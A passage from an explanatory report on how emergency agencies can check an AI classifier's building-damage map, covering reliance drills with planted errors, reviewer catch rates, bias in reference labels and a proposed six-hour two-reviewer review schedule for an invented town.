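The estimate also depends on who reads the sample. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors when they no longer had its help. Someone who has spent hours approving a classifier's labels may likewise repeat its errors when judging roofs. It is better if the reader has not yet seen the map and the labels stay hidden. Even then, the sample cannot reveal damage that the image doesn't show.

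### Drills with planted errors

Checking a sample measures the map's accuracy, but an agency also needs to know how well its reviewers check. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose deliberately putting mistakes into an AI's advice and recording whether people notice them. They compare this with the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They report no trial of the method.

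The organisers of a drill first decide what mistakes to plant, which must be serious but not too obvious. They then weigh whether to run the drill unannounced during normal work, which gives a better picture of how people behave but risks somebody acting on a planted mistake before the organisers can stop it. Afterwards they look for any harm, explain the purpose to the participants and correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. When the risks are too high, such as in nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training environment.

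Planting errors in a live damage map seems too dangerous, because responders may copy the file within minutes. An agency could instead use a map from an old disaster, preferably one with ground inspections, and plant mistakes that its classifier really made. Hunter and colleagues warn that a drill could push people into under-reliance, so the test should include plenty of correct labels and count how many of them the reviewers reject. If it contained only errors, someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

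A realistic drill takes time. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted misses, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Putting the 20 among only 100 buildings would make the drill quick but less realistic, because people search better when targets are common. To make errors as rare as they are among the invented town's unflagged buildings, the drill would need 875 buildings and take almost two and a half hours. Agencies could combine several reviewers' results to estimate the average catch rate, but not to judge each person.

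The scores also depend on the reference labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 7.8% when researchers left out ambiguous images and used an independent radiologist's reference labels. All the remaining cases were findings that both the AI and the participants had missed. The AI had raised no false alarms on those images, so the result does not show that misses were harder to catch than false alarms. A damage drill should include both kinds of error and leave out roofs whose damage experts disagree about.

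### A proposed six-hour review

Two reviewers could each assess all 1,000 buildings in the invented town in under three hours, without seeing the labels or each other's answers. With six hours available, they should assess every building instead of only a sample.

In a larger town, an agency has to choose what to check. The plan below assumes 10,000 buildings and the same error rates, so 1,250 buildings are flagged, of which 800 are damaged, and 8,750 are unflagged, of which 200 are damaged. The plan is an untested proposal. The limits in the last column are judgements that an agency should settle with its emergency managers before a disaster.

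| Time | Work for the two reviewers | Withhold the map if |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Compare the pixel size with the training images, inspect building outlines in 20 scattered places and mark areas under cloud | Pixels are coarser than any in the training images, or many outlines miss their buildings and there is no time to realign them |
| 0:30–1:45 | Each reads the same 400 random buildings alone with labels hidden: 300 unflagged and 100 flagged, in mixed order | They disagree about damage on more than 60 of the 400 |
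| 1:45–2:15 | Settle the disagreements, then reveal the classifier's labels | 15 or more of the 300 unflagged buildings are damaged, or fewer than a third of the 100 flagged ones are |
| 2:15–4:45 | Divide the 1,250 flagged buildings and the 500 least certain unflagged ones, and judge each before its label appears | Either reviewer finds a fault that runs across the map, such as shadows marked as damage, and cannot correct it |
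| 4:45–5:35 | Where a first judgement and a label differ, the other reviewer judges the building without seeing either | – |
| 5:35–6:00 | Attach an image to each label, state the estimated error rates and release the map | The random sample is still unfinished |

The two reviewers check the random sample early, before they start to judge damage the way the classifier does, and while there is still time to try another approach if the results are bad. Mixing flagged and unflagged buildings keeps the reviewers from guessing the labels.

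At the town's assumed error rates, the sample of 300 would contain about seven damaged buildings that the classifier missed. From that, the reviewers could estimate that between about 1% and 5% of the unflagged buildings, or roughly 80 to 420, are damaged. A map of this quality would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the limit of 15 missed buildings and being stopped. If the classifier had found only about half the damage, leaving 8% of the unflagged buildings damaged, the limit would stop the map about 98% of the time. These calculations assume that the reviewers recognise all the damage in the sample. They will probably overlook some, so an agency that knows its reviewers' catch rate from drills should lower the limit accordingly.

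The released map would still miss many damaged buildings. If the 500 least certain unflagged buildings include 80 of the 200 missed ones, the reviewers can find at most those 80 and about four more from the sample, so recall would rise from 80% to 88% at best. Wrongly dismissing 5% of the 800 correct flags would cancel nearly half of that gain, so a second person looks at each disagreement. The map should label the remaining buildings "no damage flagged, not individually checked", and buildings under cloud "not seen".

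The schedule has no breaks, and the reviewers will not finish on time if each building takes 20 seconds. They should time the first 50 buildings. If they are too slow, they should first drop the 500 uncertain buildings, then check flags only in the streets that managers name as urgent and mark flagged buildings elsewhere "unchecked". They should keep the random sample because it provides their only estimate of the missed damage.

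If they withhold the map at 2:15, they should still send the photograph to the emergency managers and ask which areas matter most. By 5:35 they could assess about 2,400 buildings in those areas by eye, nearly a quarter of the town's buildings.
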